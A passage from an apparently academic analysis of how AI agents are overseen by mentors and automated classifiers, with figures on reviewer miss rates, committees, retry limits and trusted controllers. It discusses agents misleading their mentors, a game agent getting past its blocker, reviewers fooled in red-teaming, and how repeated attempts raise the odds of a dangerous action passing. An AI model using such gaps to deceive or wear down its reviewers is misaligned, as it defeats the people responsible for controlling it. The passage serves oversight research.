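The cautious imitator doesn't seek reward, and the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues neither observe payoffs nor plan ahead, so these designs give the agent no reason to prefer one answer from the mentor over another. Kosoy's agent does plan for reward, so it could have such a reason. Her theorem handles this by assuming that the mentor is safe in every state the agent can bring about, including any state in which the agent has misled the mentor.

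Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its plans as if it would choose every future action itself. It ignores what the mentor might do when asked, so it has nothing to gain from influencing her responses. It could still gain from influencing her if she also controls its reward. Their result that a sufficiently pessimistic agent doesn't find unprecedented events useful would apply to the first time it deceived her, but only if some program within the limits of the hypothesis class could recognize deception. The safety theorem also doesn't restrict the mentor's own choices, so it would still hold if the agent misled her into taking a fatal action.

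Trębacz and colleagues observe that training an agent to complete tasks puts pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The Road Runner program got around its overseer without understanding it, because some ways of dying got past the blocker and earned points. OpenAI therefore uses a separate model as the reviewer and watches for attempts by the main agent to trick it, but red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) still found cases where the reviewer could be misled.

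Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier sees, so that they can't sway its decision. When the researchers left in the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. But removing them means the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel. A designer could protect a human mentor in a similar way by showing her the situation and asking what she would do before she sees the proposal, which would also have her choose an action herself instead of only approving the agent's.

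Limits on repeated attempts help too. Claude Code returns control to the user after its classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent stopped after three refusals in a row would succeed 43% of the time, compared with 98% if it could make 20 attempts.

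### Committees, slower review and trusted policies

A committee helps if its members notice different things, but the voting rule matters. Suppose three reviewers each catch 95% of dangerous proposals, independently. A majority vote catches 99.3%, and a rule that lets any member veto catches 99.99%. If each reviewer catches only 13.6%, like the paid testers, the veto rule catches 35% and a majority vote catches 5%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Under either rule, the committee takes three times as much human time as a single reviewer.

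Real reviewers also tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer can make a system less cautious. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, and the second reviews only actions the first has flagged and can overrule it. The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of the 52 real cases missed from 6.6% to 17%.

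Slower review gives the mentor time to investigate. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments the agent could block any action that might lead somewhere new and send it to a human to judge later. The mentor then wouldn't have to be constantly available, but this works only if waiting is safe, as it may be for a software update but not for a boiler under rising pressure. People may also pay closer attention when they review fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

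A trusted policy, such as a conventional boiler controller, can also take the human's place. The controller responds in milliseconds at any hour and follows the same rule every time. The designer has its code, so she can make sure the agent's hypotheses include it. The remaining difficulty is safety in unfamiliar situations, because a controller designed for the old pipes may do the wrong thing after a plumber has moved one.

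Learned reviewers cover more situations than a hand-written controller but are less predictable. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overstepped, but Kosoy's theorem requires a mentor who never makes a fatal choice. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives a robot's supervising agent a larger role than reviewing actions. The agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, and a human can still take over as a backstop. But it learns at the same time as the robot it supervises, so its policy isn't fixed either.

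These reviewers leave much less work for the user. In OpenAI's sample, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases. The other three went to the user, which would take about six minutes of her time at two minutes each. No person checked the 713 approved actions before they ran, so however careful she is, she couldn't have caught anything the reviewer missed among them.
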